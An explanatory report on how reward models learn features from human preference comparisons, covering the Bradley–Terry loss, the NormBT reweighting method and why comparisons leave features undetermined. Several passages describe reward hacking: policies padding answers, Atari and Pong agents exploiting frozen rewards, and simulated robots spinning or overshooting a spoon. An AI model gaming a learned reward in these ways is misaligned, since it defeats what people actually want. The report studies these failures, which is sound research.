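# Shaping the internal features of reward models with human preference data

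## How a reward model turns comparisons into features and a score

A reward model is a neural network that gives a behaviour or an answer a single number, its score. It learns to do this from preference comparisons, which are judgements that one of two items is better than the other. Engineers then use the score to train a second system, or to pick the best of several outputs from that system. The method exists because people can often recognise good behaviour without being able to write a formula for it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that scrambles an egg. It is unclear how to express that goal in terms of the robot's sensors, but a person can watch two attempts and pick the better one. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the reward model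 as learning what to achieve and the second system as learning how to achieve it.

The network computes its score from internal features, which are properties of the input that it has learned to represent. Two reward models can compute the same scores from different features, and the difference shows only when the inputs change.

### One comparison, step by step

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many language models. A user asks whether the model knows who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa, added that political positions can change, and advised checking a recent source. The second answer won the comparison, so it is called the chosen answer and "Jacob Zuma" the rejected one.

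The reward model reads the prompt together with one answer at a time, split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its backbone is a language model that has already learned to predict the next token across a large body of text. The backbone turns each token into a vector that can draw on everything before it. The vector at the last token, called the hidden state h, can therefore draw on the whole prompt and answer. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) explains that the standard recipe applies the loss only at that position and discards the outputs at all the others. Liu and colleagues report that h contains 768 numbers in the smallest GPT-2, 4,096 in LLaMA 7B, and 12,288 in GPT-3.

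The reward head then reduces h to one number. In its simplest form, the head is a weight vector w of the same length as h, and the score is r = w·h, which multiplies each entry of h by the matching entry of w and adds up the products. The input affects the score only through h. *Probing Preference Representations* (2025) calls the trained h a "preference representation".

Suppose the model gives the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected answer 0.4 (invented scores, for the arithmetic). The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns the difference into a probability:

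P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r_chosen − r_rejected), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69. The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) = −log 0.69 ≈ 0.37

With the two scores swapped, the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17. Equal scores give a loss of log 2, about 0.693, which is close to the probability above only by coincidence. Training adjusts the numbers in the network to reduce the average loss over thousands of pairs. With a linear head, the score difference is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), so fitting w amounts to a logistic regression on differences between hidden states, as Liu and colleagues point out. The zero point of the scale is arbitrary because the loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss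 as 1.2 and 0.4.

Projects differ in how much of the network they train on the comparisons. *CRISP* (2026), a project on cultural propriety, added a randomly initialized linear head to Qwen3 backbones of 0.6 and 4 billion parameters and trained backbone and head together. *OR Else* (2026) froze a Llama backbone of about a billion parameters and trained only a small two-layer head on 8,000 pairs. Training only the head can change how it selects and combines the features already in h, but changing h itself requires training the backbone.

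A preference label may come from a person, a simulated person (a program that is given the true goal and answers accordingly), or another model acting as judge. According to *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), human raters labelled the open datasets HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, while GPT-4-class models labelled UltraFeedback and the Tülu 3 mixture.

Some language reward models have no scoring head. *GRAM* (2025) calls the design above discriminative and contrasts it with a generative one, in which a language model reads both answers at once and predicts the token "A" or "B".

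### The robot version

For a robot, the two items are stretches of behaviour. Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The person picked a clip, called them equal, or declined to compare them. The researchers left the declined pairs out of the data. The reward network gave a number to every moment of a clip, based on what the robot observed and did, and these numbers were added to give the clip's score. Two clips with scores of 1.2 and 0.4 would again give a probability of 0.69. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower 0.69 to about 0.67.

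Some robots were trained with human labels, mostly from contractors, and others with labels from a simulated person that always picked the clip with the higher true reward. With 700 labels, the robots nearly matched robots trained on the true reward. Depending on the task, human labels were between half as efficient and just as efficient as simulated ones, except on one walking task, where they did better.

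Current robot reward models start from pretrained backbones, and some use comparisons differently. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) builds its reward model on a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. One head reads the hidden state after each video frame and estimates how far the task has progressed. A separate head reads a hidden state at the end of a pair of videos and predicts which video shows the better attempt. This second head is a two-way classifier, so its loss does not subtract one progress score from another. Comparisons can therefore affect the progress score only by changing the features in the backbone that both heads share.

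The training code built these pairs without anyone labelling them for comparison. It paired an expert's attempt with a failed one, a video of the requested task with a video of another task, or a clip played forwards with the same clip partly rewound. The comparison loss made Robometer better at telling successful attempts from poor ones, even when all the training videos came from experts. The researchers suggest that comparisons gave the model a more structured internal representation. That explanation is plausible, but a gain in performance is not a direct measurement of the hidden states.

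### What a feature is, and why it matters

A feature is a property of the input that the hidden state encodes, such as the length of an answer, its correctness, or the distance between a gripper and a cup. A feature often corresponds to a direction in h, and the further h lies along that direction, the more of the property the input has. The weights in w determine how much the score rises or falls as the property increases.

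In the PRISM comparison, the chosen answer had the right name, but it was also much longer and more cautious than the rejected one. The label does not record which of these differences led to the preference. Suppose a toy hidden state has just two entries, correctness (1 or 0) and length (0.9 for long, 0.1 for short). Reward model A computes 0.4 + 0.8 × correctness, and reward model B computes 0.3 + 1.0 × length.

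| Answer | Correctness | Length | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and right (chosen in training) | 1 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Short and wrong (rejected in training) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Short and right (new) | 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Long and wrong (new) | 0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 |

Both models have a loss of 0.37 on the training pair, but they rank the responses in the new pair in opposite orders. If every training pair resembled the first, adding more of them would not distinguish the two models.

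Real reward models can also match human comparisons about equally well yet prefer different responses. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five backbones that differed only in their random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. On a summarisation task with human labels, the 25 largest models agreed with held-out comparisons 71.4% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each chose the best of 16 new summaries, they chose different ones more than half the time. Models that shared a pretraining run agreed more often, which suggests that the backbone is one source of the disagreement.

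Later work found the backbone's influence in widely used reward models. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that the same developer trained on the same preference data but with different backbones. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the model built on Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, and the one built on Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own pairs of models under identical settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two backbones narrowed early in training and then stopped closing. It took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more to reduce the difference between Llama and Gemma, and a model built on Qwen still differed from both after 100,000. These tests score single words, so they show an inherited bias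 in the output but leave open how the hidden states carry it. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports a related, slight bias toward text written by the reward model's own base model.

### Spurious features and reward hacking

If people chose the long answer in the table because it was right, then length is a spurious feature, meaning that it goes with the chosen answer in the training data but is not why people prefer it. A language model trained against model B can raise its score by padding every answer, although the padding doesn't help readers and would not raise the score under model A. Raising the learned score without improving the answers by people's own judgement is called reward hacking.

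*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition, in which a feature is spurious on given data if the average true reward does not vary with it when the prompt and all the other features under study are held fixed. The definition is specific to the data because the same feature can be spurious in some cases and a good reason to prefer an answer in others. Flattery is an example. In the three preference datasets that *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines, preferred answers validate the user somewhat more on average, but the largest margins often occur where agreement was appropriate.

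A reward model can strongly prefer a property that annotators favored only slightly in the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one property. One pair, for example, made the same point about exercise and blood pressure in plain language and in clinical jargon. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per property. For jargon, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Yet in a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers contained jargon, annotators had chosen that answer just 54.4% of the time. The models' preference for lists, by contrast, was fairly close to people's.

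Researchers can also plant a spurious feature. In an experiment in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), they added the same sycophantic phrase to the start of 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If the phrase was added to each answer independently, a model that always picked the answer with the phrase, and guessed when both or neither had it, would get 80% of the pairs right.

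A reward model for robot videos can use elapsed time as a shortcut. Later frames in a successful demonstration are nearly always closer to completion, so a score that only rises over time looks like a good measure of progress. In *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 27 evaluators on real-robot videos that included stalls and reversals. They found that moment-by-moment scores followed the course of the execution more closely than the state of the task.

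Reward hacking appeared in early experiments. Leike and colleagues reproduce an Atari experiment in which researchers froze a trained reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's score rose while the game score collapsed. Christiano and colleagues saw something similar in Pong when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played endless volleys.

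The obvious fix is to subtract the unwanted feature from the score. Lamparth and colleagues tried this on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by penalizing every token it wrote. The answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also expressed more confidence and became less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Neither change happened in training without the penalty. Penalizing length had shifted the training pressure to expressed confidence. This is a reason to look at several features together, though it does not show that methods acting on the hidden states would do better.

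### Three routes from human data to the features

Human judgements can shape the features through the score alone, through a direct constraint on the hidden states, or through extra labels that mark which features matter.

Training through the score alone uses only the Bradley–Terry loss. The gradient passes from the score difference back through the reward head into the backbone, and any feature that separates chosen from rejected items can lower the loss. Better comparisons can still help. Bharadwaj and colleagues added pairs in which the wordy, flattering or jargon-laden version was always labelled as rejected, and average disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. They assigned these labels by construction, without collecting new human judgements.

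A direct constraint adds a second term to the loss:

total loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) + λ · C(h)

Here C(h) is a penalty computed from the hidden states, and λ sets its weight. The penalty may use separate human data, such as judgements about which two of three items are most alike. The aim is then representation alignment, the degree to which similarities between hidden states match the similarities people see between the items. Someone who cares about correctness would group the two right answers in the table and set the long wrong one apart. Hidden states that place the two long answers closest together are poorly aligned with that judgement, even if the head ranks every training pair correctly.

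Annotators can provide extra labels besides which response they prefer. They might rate correctness and style separately, or state that length should not count. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) lists corrections, numerical ratings and natural language among the other kinds of feedback in use. Such labels can settle what the PRISM comparison left unclear, but each item takes more work. They may also be noisier. Christiano and colleagues chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than absolute scores.

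## What the standard preference loss does to the hidden states

The gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss determines how each comparison changes the model. It measures how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases, and training moves each parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.

### The direct push

The standard preference loss is −log σ(d), where d is the score difference r_chosen − r_rejected. Its derivative with respect to d is −(1 − σ(d)). The factor 1 − σ(d) is the prediction error, the probability the model assigns to the rejected answer winning. It is 0.5 when the scores tie, close to 0 when the chosen answer scores much higher, and close to 1 when the rejected answer scores much higher.

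With a linear head, d = w·h_chosen − w·h_rejected. Raising h_chosen therefore changes d at the rate w, and raising h_rejected changes it at the rate −w. The chain rule gives:

gradient on h_chosen = −(1 − σ(d)) w

gradient on h_rejected = +(1 − σ(d)) w

*On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (Hong, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the same two gradients. Training steps go against the gradient, so the loss pushes h_chosen along w and pushes h_rejected equally hard in the opposite direction. It doesn't directly push either hidden state in any other direction.

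Of the two toy models that scored answers on correctness and length, model A has w = (0.8, 0) and uses only correctness, while model B has w = (0, 1) and uses only length. Both gave the training pair a score difference of 0.8, so both have an error of 0.31. The push on the chosen answer's hidden state is (0.25, 0) in model A and (0, 0.31) in model B, so the same human judgement strengthens the correctness feature in model A and the length feature in model B.

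The head changes at the same time. Its gradient is −(1 − σ(d))(h_chosen − h_rejected), and in the toy pair the two hidden states differ by (1, 0.8). One step therefore raises the head's weights on both correctness and length in both models. After that step, the gradient on model A's hidden states also has a small length component.

Engineers usually start w at random, so the earliest pushes follow an arbitrary direction. Research on fine-tuning in general had already identified this problem. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) argued that a random head can distort good pretrained features and recommended training the head alone before the whole network. *How to prepare your task head for finetuning* (2023) examined stopping that first stage early so that the features could still adapt a little. In language models, *Understanding Linear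 Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective* (2024) found that training the head first reduces later feature change because it makes the predictions more accurate and the head's weight vector longer. More accurate predictions have smaller errors, which produce smaller pushes in the gradient formula. A longer w makes each push larger, but it also lets a smaller movement of h produce the same score difference.

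### Side effects of shared weights

A hidden state is an output of the backbone, so training cannot move it directly. It can only change the backbone's weights, which every input shares. Let J_x be the matrix of rates at which the entries of h for input x respond to those weights. To a first approximation, one step on one pair, with learning rate η, changes the hidden state of any input x by

Δh_x ≈ η (1 − σ(d)) J_x (J_chosen − J_rejected)ᵀ w

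The matrix product in front of w can change its direction. Training on a comparison can therefore alter features that the head gives no weight, even for answers that nobody compared. The preference label sets the sign and size of this change, but the network's architecture and current weights determine its direction. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, note that the terms from backbone updates are hard to interpret for this reason.

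Freezing the backbone removes those terms. Razin and colleagues show that one step then changes the score of a new answer by η(1 − σ(d)) times the dot product h_new·(h_chosen − h_rejected). In the toy example, this dot product is 1.08 for the short, right answer and 0.72 for the long, wrong one, so the short, right answer gains more. If the backbone encoded length with numbers twice as large, the dot products would be 1.32 and 2.88, and the long, wrong answer would gain more from the same human label. The scale of a feature in the backbone therefore affects how quickly the head comes to depend on it.

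Razin and colleagues also ran an experiment that trained all the weights. They wrote four answers that agreed with a given statement and four that disagreed, and labelled the agreeing ones as chosen. They then tested the models on paraphrases. Reward models with a linear head ranked every paraphrased pair correctly. Models that computed the score from the probability a language model assigns to the answer ranked only about 2% correctly. The result fits the idea that a linear head generalizes through similar hidden states, although agreement is an easy property to detect. On ordinary chat data, however, paraphrasing lowered the accuracy of the linear-head models.

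### Growing distances

The loss falls as d grows, and d is the product of three quantities: the length of w, the distance ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖ between the hidden states, and the cosine of the angle between w and their difference. Hong and colleagues found that the length of w stayed near its starting value of 1 in four Llama and Qwen reward models, though its direction may have changed. In the two 3-billion-parameter models they tracked during training, the distances between chosen and rejected hidden states grew on average and became more spread out, with a tail of pairs very far apart.

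One hypothesis is that reward models overfit their training comparisons mainly because the lengths of their hidden states vary too much. The proposed remedy adds a penalty equal to the square of the average score in each batch. Models trained with the penalty had more uniform hidden-state lengths and, on unseen prompts and answers, agreed more closely with ArmoRM, a reward model used as a substitute for human judgement. The penalty also changes the scores, so these results don't establish that the more uniform lengths caused the improvement.

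The penalty also does not match the gradient that Hong and colleagues print for it. As written, the penalty pushes every answer in a batch equally, in proportion to the batch's average score. The printed gradient is proportional to each answer's own score, which would follow from penalizing the average of the squared scores. Either version pushes the hidden states only along w, as any penalty computed from the scores must. A contrastive loss acts on the hidden states themselves, so it can also push them in other directions.

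### Which comparisons change the model most

Distance also affects how much the model learns from each pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, split the size of the gradient into prediction error and distance. For the reward head the split is exact:

size of head gradient = (1 − σ(d)) · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

For the backbone they derive only an upper bound:

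size of backbone gradient ≤ (1 − σ(d)) · ‖w‖ · L · ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

The bound assumes smoothness, meaning that if two answers have nearby hidden states, those states respond almost identically to a change in the backbone's weights. The constant L limits how fast the responses can diverge as the distance between the states grows. Under this assumption, the push to raise one answer's score and the push to lower the other's nearly cancel in the shared weights when the pair is close, because a change that raises one score raises the other by almost as much. The bound does not guarantee a large backbone update for a distant pair. The assumption could also fail, since two very different texts might happen to have similar hidden states yet respond differently.

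For example, let w = (0, 1), and let the hidden states differ by (3, 0) in one pair and by (0.3, 0) in another. Both differences are orthogonal to w, so the scores tie and the error is 0.5 in both pairs. The head gradients have sizes 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, so the first pair changes the head ten times as much, even though the model is equally wrong about both. The gradient with respect to each hidden state has size 0.5 in both pairs, because it does not depend on the distance between the hidden states.

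A larger error can do little to make up for a small distance between two answers' hidden states, because the difference between a linear head's scores cannot exceed ‖w‖ times that distance. If w has length 1 and the distance is 0.3, the error must lie between about 0.43 and 0.57.

Xie and colleagues tested the backbone part empirically. They grouped pairs with nearly the same score difference, and hence nearly the same error, and measured the gradient of the whole model. Within each group, the gradient grew with distance. They also measured how distance correlates with the sensitivity of the score difference to all the model's weights. The correlation was 0.93 for a reward model built on gemma-2b-it, a 2-billion-parameter model. For one built on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of training and 0.93 after some training. Distance is therefore a good proxy for sensitivity in these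 two models, though less reliable for Llama early in training.

The imbalance affects some kinds of comparison more than others. *RewardBench* (2024) is a benchmark of prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning). The Reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states on average and received the weakest updates. A typical Safety pair matches a refusal with a harmful answer, and the two texts share little. In contrast, one Reasoning pair contains two programs for finding the largest prime factor of a number n that differ by a single character. The correct program checks whether each divisor j is prime, while the faulty one checks n itself. Since the task states that n is not prime, the faulty program always returns 1.

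Xie and colleagues call this dependence on distance a bias because they claim distance is a poor measure of how much a comparison should count. That claim has to be tested by changing the weighting. The gradient itself is correct, since any linear model learns faster from inputs that differ more.

### How NormBT reweights the pairs

NormBT, the method Xie and colleagues propose, multiplies the loss on each pair by a weight that falls as the distance grows. Training proceeds as follows:

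1. The model computes both hidden states and the distance D = ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖, which an ordinary training pass already makes available.
2. The training code computes the weight a = m / (D + ε), where m is a running mean of past distances and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. It treats a as a fixed number when computing gradients, so the model cannot lower its loss simply by moving hidden states apart to shrink the weight.
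3. The pair contributes −a · log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected) to the loss.
4. The code updates the running mean to 0.9 times its old value plus 0.1 times the average distance in the current batch.

In the example above, the average of the two distances is 1.65. If we set m to 1.65 and ignore ε, the weights are 1.65 / 3 = 0.55 and 1.65 / 0.3 = 5.5. Both head gradients then have size 0.825.

Equalizing the head gradients makes the direct push on the hidden states unequal. It is now 0.275 for the distant pair and 2.75 for the close one, compared with 0.5 for each under the standard loss. NormBT depends on near-cancellation in the backbone to offset this difference. An ideal weight would divide by the full sensitivity of the score difference, making the whole gradient equal to the prediction error, but computing that sensitivity takes extra backward passes for each pair.

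NormBT uses a running mean because distances drift as the backbone trains. Xie and colleagues state that it keeps the weights near 1 on average, but this holds only when distances vary modestly. In the example, the two weights average about 3. When distances vary widely, the weighting makes the steps larger overall as well as rebalancing them. For the standard loss, the researchers searched over learning rates and reported the best result, so step size alone is less likely to explain NormBT's advantage.

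### What NormBT gained

Xie and colleagues trained the two backbones named above on two sets of 80,000 comparisons each. The sets were a random sample from Unified-Feedback, a collection of open preference datasets, and version 0.2 of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K. Xie and colleagues describe the data as human-annotated or curated, but Hong and colleagues call the Skywork set synthetic, so the gains do not measure learning from human labels alone. The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench, with averages over the four categories.

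| Backbone and data | Reasoning, standard loss | Reasoning, NormBT | Average, standard loss | Average, NormBT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, Unified-Feedback | 75.4 | 80.7 | 72.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama, Unified-Feedback | 71.7 | 76.9 | 74.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma, Skywork | 77.5 | 80.7 | 78.6 | 80.1 |
| Llama, Skywork | 67.1 | 74.6 | 80.3 | 81.5 |

For Llama on Unified-Feedback, the paper gives an average of 75.24 for the standard loss, but the four category scores average 74.70. This report uses 74.70.

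Reasoning scores improved in every setting and accounted for most of the average gain. With Llama on Skywork, Chat fell by 2.2 points and Safety by 1.1. Chat-Hard scores barely changed in any setting. Gemma trained on Unified-Feedback scored about 40% on Chat-Hard with either loss, which is worse than guessing. It systematically preferred the wrong answers, and changing how much each training pair counts did not correct this.

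In five repeated runs with Gemma on 40,000 pairs, the Reasoning gain was 5.2 ± 2.1 points and the average gain was 1.5 ± 0.6. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain. On RewardBench pairs where models trained with the two losses disagreed, NormBT's extra correct answers were concentrated among pairs whose hidden states were close together, as expected from the analysis. One Gemma model also improved on three other benchmarks, by 4.1 points on RewardBench 2 but only 1.1 on RM-Bench and 0.5 on Preference Proxy Evaluations.

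The comparison methods mostly changed the error part of the gradient. One required the score difference to exceed the gap between the two answers' ratings, another multiplied the loss by that gap, and label smoothing softened the targets. With Gemma on Unified-Feedback, they averaged 71.2, 72.5 and 70.0, against 73.6 for NormBT, and adding NormBT improved each one. Hong and colleagues' penalty left the average unchanged at 72.2. Capping very large gradients raised the Reasoning score to 78.0, a gain about half as large as NormBT's. Some of NormBT's benefit may therefore come from limiting extreme updates, but results vary too much between runs to tell how much.

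Changing NormBT's design lowered its scores substantially. Replacing the distance at the last token with cosine similarity reduced the average to 71.9, and using hidden states averaged over all tokens reduced it to 69.7. Neither substitute matches the quantity in the head's gradient. Without the running mean, the average fell to 67.8 and Reasoning to 65.0, well below the standard loss. If typical distances were much larger than 1, removing the running mean also shrank every training step, so the drop may partly reflect a learning rate that was too low. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent with momentum throughout. NormBT's benefit remains untested with Adam, which is more common for language models and already rescales each weight's updates by its recent gradients.

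Xie and colleagues also used the Gemma reward models to pick the best of up to 402 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. A 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on all of Unified-Feedback gave higher scores to the answers that NormBT picked. This shows better agreement with a larger model trained on related data, but people did not judge the answers.

### Close pairs with wrong labels

Two hidden states can be close because the answers differ in a small but decisive way, or because the answers are near-duplicates and the label is nearly random. The standard loss gives both kinds of pair little influence. NormBT raises the influence of both because it cannot distinguish between them.

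If the label on the close pair in the example is wrong, the standard loss moves the head by 0.15 in the wrong direction, and NormBT moves it by 0.825. To fit the label, the model must separate two nearly identical answers by a slight difference, which may be a spurious feature. NormBT raises the share of total weight that falls on wrong labels if labelling errors become more common as answers become more alike, but not if they are equally common at every distance. The first case is likely wherever annotators struggle to tell the answers apart.

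Xie and colleagues acknowledge the risk but reply that their datasets are mostly human-annotated or carefully curated, and that they removed pairs with identical ratings, so the remaining close pairs are more likely to be hard than meaningless. They also advise care with data that has substantial noise or many near-duplicates. Their filter still keeps pairs whose ratings differ by a single point, a gap that a noisy rating can produce. They did not test NormBT on deliberately corrupted labels. A direct test would flip labels only among the closest pairs and find the error rate at which NormBT's advantage on Reasoning disappears.

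## Why comparisons alone leave the features undetermined

Even if every label were correct, unlimited comparisons would not determine the features. In statistical terms, the features are not identifiable from comparisons, for three reasons. Different hidden states can produce the same scores. Two properties can go together in all the training pairs, so either one could explain the labels. And annotators can disagree in ways that no single score can represent, however good the features are.

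### Different hidden states, identical scores

Take any invertible matrix A. Replace every hidden state h by Ah, and replace the head w by A⁻ᵀw, the inverse transpose of A times w. The new score is

(A⁻ᵀw)·(Ah) = wᵀA⁻¹Ah = w·h

Two reward models can have different internal features and still give the same score to every input, including inputs that nobody has compared. Their Bradley–Terry loss is then also the same, so no number of comparisons can distinguish them.

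Toy model A has weights (0.8, 0) on correctness and length. Suppose a new hidden state has correctness plus length as its first entry and length alone as its second. The head that produces the same scores is now (0.8, −0.8), because 0.8 × (correctness + length) − 0.8 × length = 0.8 × correctness. Someone who saw the negative weight on the length entry might conclude that the model penalizes long answers, although its score does not depend on length.

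Another choice of A stretches length by a factor of three and leaves the head at (0.8, 0). In the original hidden states, the short, right answer is 0.8 away from the long, right one and 1 away from the short, wrong one. After stretching, these distances are 2.4 and 1, so the nearest neighbour of the short, right answer is now a wrong answer, even though every score is unchanged.

The features are even less determined than the choice of A implies. Any change to h perpendicular to w also leaves the score unchanged, even if the change varies from input to input in a complicated way. In a backbone where h has 4,096 numbers, the score constrains one combination of them and leaves the other 4,095 dimensions unconstrained.

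A network's features are more constrained when it has many outputs. A classifier computes a dot product with h for each class, and enough of these dot products fix h up to a linear transformation. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (2020) proved this for a large family of models that learn to predict labels. In its finite-data experiments, the learned features came closer to agreeing up to a linear transformation as the networks and datasets grew. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) extends the theory to earlier layers. It finds that their features are nearly determined up to rotations, reflections and shifts, under a condition on how much the later layers distort distances. Next-token prediction has tens of thousands of outputs, so pretraining constrains a backbone's features far more than a single score can.

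Giving the reward model several outputs still leaves its features undetermined if people only compare whole items. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) studies a model in which each preference depends on the sum of several objectives and on how strongly they conflict. Enough varied comparisons determine the sum for every behaviour, but not the individual objectives. With two objectives, swapping their labels leaves the preference probabilities unchanged. With three or more, so do infinitely many rotations and reflections of the objectives.

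Whether this matters depends on how the hidden states are used. The table lists three changes to h, each with w adjusted to keep the scores the same.

| Change to h | Distances between hidden states | A new linear head trained on few labels | Meaning of single entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation or reflection | Same | Same scores, if plain gradient descent starts from zero weights | Changes |
| Stretching or mixing entries | Change | Can learn different scores | Changes if entries mix |
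| Removing a feature that w ignores | Change | Cannot use the feature | The feature is gone |

None of these changes matters if the model is frozen and used only to rank answers, because its rankings stay the same, even on new answers. The changes matter once training resumes or another task reuses the backbone. A new linear head could undo any invertible A if it had unlimited labels, but with few labels it comes to depend on whatever features the backbone encodes on a large scale, as the earlier example with doubled length numbers showed. Rotations are harmless in both cases but can mislead anyone who reads the entries of h one by one.

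### Properties that go together

Comparisons can also fail to separate two properties that go together in the training data, as correctness and length do in the toy training pair. The hidden states of that pair differ by (1, 0.8), so the data constrain the head only through the sum w₁ + 0.8w₂. This sum is 0.8 for both model A, which uses only correctness, and model B, which uses only length. It is also 0.8 for a head of (1.6, −1), which rewards correctness and penalizes length. Liu and colleagues state the general result that comparisons identify only the directions of the head that affect score differences.

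Better comparisons can remove this ambiguity, but not the one in the choice of A. Models A and B rank the short, right answer and the long, wrong one in opposite orders, so a single label on that pair is enough to distinguish them. With a frozen backbone, the observed differences in h must span all its dimensions to determine the whole head.

*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only between items or features linked by similar training comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems and programs only with programs, any ranking of a poem against a program depends on features the two happen to share.

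Correlations in real data are rarely perfect, but imperfect ones also cause problems. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) trained Bradley–Terry models on data in which two underlying factors were correlated to varying degrees. At every level of correlation, the models remained accurate on new pairs of the same kind. Their accuracy fell significantly on pairs that broke the correlation, because the training data had too few examples that distinguished the two factors. Eisenstein and colleagues compared 25 language reward models and found that they tended to disagree more as a language model was trained against one of them.

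More data of the same kind can even favour the spurious feature. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, consider data in which, for a given prompt, the chosen and rejected answers come independently from two distributions. They show that the Bradley–Terry loss then recovers

r(answer) = log [ p_chosen(answer) / p_rejected(answer) ]

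up to a constant. A property that is more common among chosen answers therefore raises the score, whatever made it more common. Take the sycophantic phrase that researchers planted in 80% of chosen answers and 20% of rejected ones. If they added it independently of everything else in the answers, the best-fitting score gives the phrase a bonus of log(0.8/0.2) − log(0.2/0.8) = log 16, or about 2.8. Even a model that measured quality perfectly could lower its loss by using the phrase.

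*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* describes the goal as causal invariance, meaning the score should not change with attributes that have no causal effect on the true reward. The comparisons do not identify which attributes those are.

### Causal confusion in robot simulations

*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem in preference learning. It used three main simulated robotics tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth. In Itch Scratching, the robot scratches a spot on a person's arm.

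The researchers took an expert policy and replaced some or all of its actions with random ones to get behaviour of varying quality. They labelled each pair of attempts with the task's true reward function instead of using human labels. The largest training set had 52,326 comparisons, every possible pair of 324 attempts. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and a reference policy on the true reward. In the table, the first number in each of the last two columns is for the policy trained on the learned reward.

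| Task | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Learned reward: trained on learned / true reward | Success rate: trained on learned / true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | 10% / 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | 60% / 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | 1% / 97% |

The middle column shows that in each task, the learned reward scored the worse policy higher than the better one. The reward itself was therefore wrong, which rules out weak policy training as the main explanation.

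In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun. Fast rotation had a slight positive correlation with the true reward in the training data, and the reward model gave it a small positive weight. The arm spun far faster than it ever had in the training data, so even a small weight produced a large score.

In Feeding, the reward model confused a property that did matter, the distance between spoon and mouth, with the signed distance. In nearly all the training attempts, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, where the two distances rise and fall together. The model learned the signed distance, so it gave even higher scores when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head.

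Increasing the number of comparisons from 780 to 52,326 raised the success rate from 6% to 60% in Feeding, but only from 4% to 10% in Reacher and from 0% to 1% in Itch Scratching. The extra comparisons came from more attempts, but every attempt was a noisy version of the same expert's behaviour.

Tien and colleagues then varied one condition at a time:

- **Distractor features.** These are inputs, such as joint angles, that have no effect on the true reward. Removing them from Reacher greatly improved the policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number left in. Removing them from Feeding brought no benefit, because the main confusion there concerned the distance to the mouth.
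- **Label noise.** A simulated person who made occasional errors, or who skipped pairs in which both attempts were poor, produced reward models with test accuracy at least as high as noise-free labels did, but far worse policies. In one comparison, fewer than 3% of the labels were wrong. In Feeding, the reward learned from noisy labels was closer to the true reward on the training behaviour than the noise-free version was (0.136 against 0.165 on a measure where 0 means no difference). On the behaviour that appeared during policy training it was further away (0.164 against 0.130).
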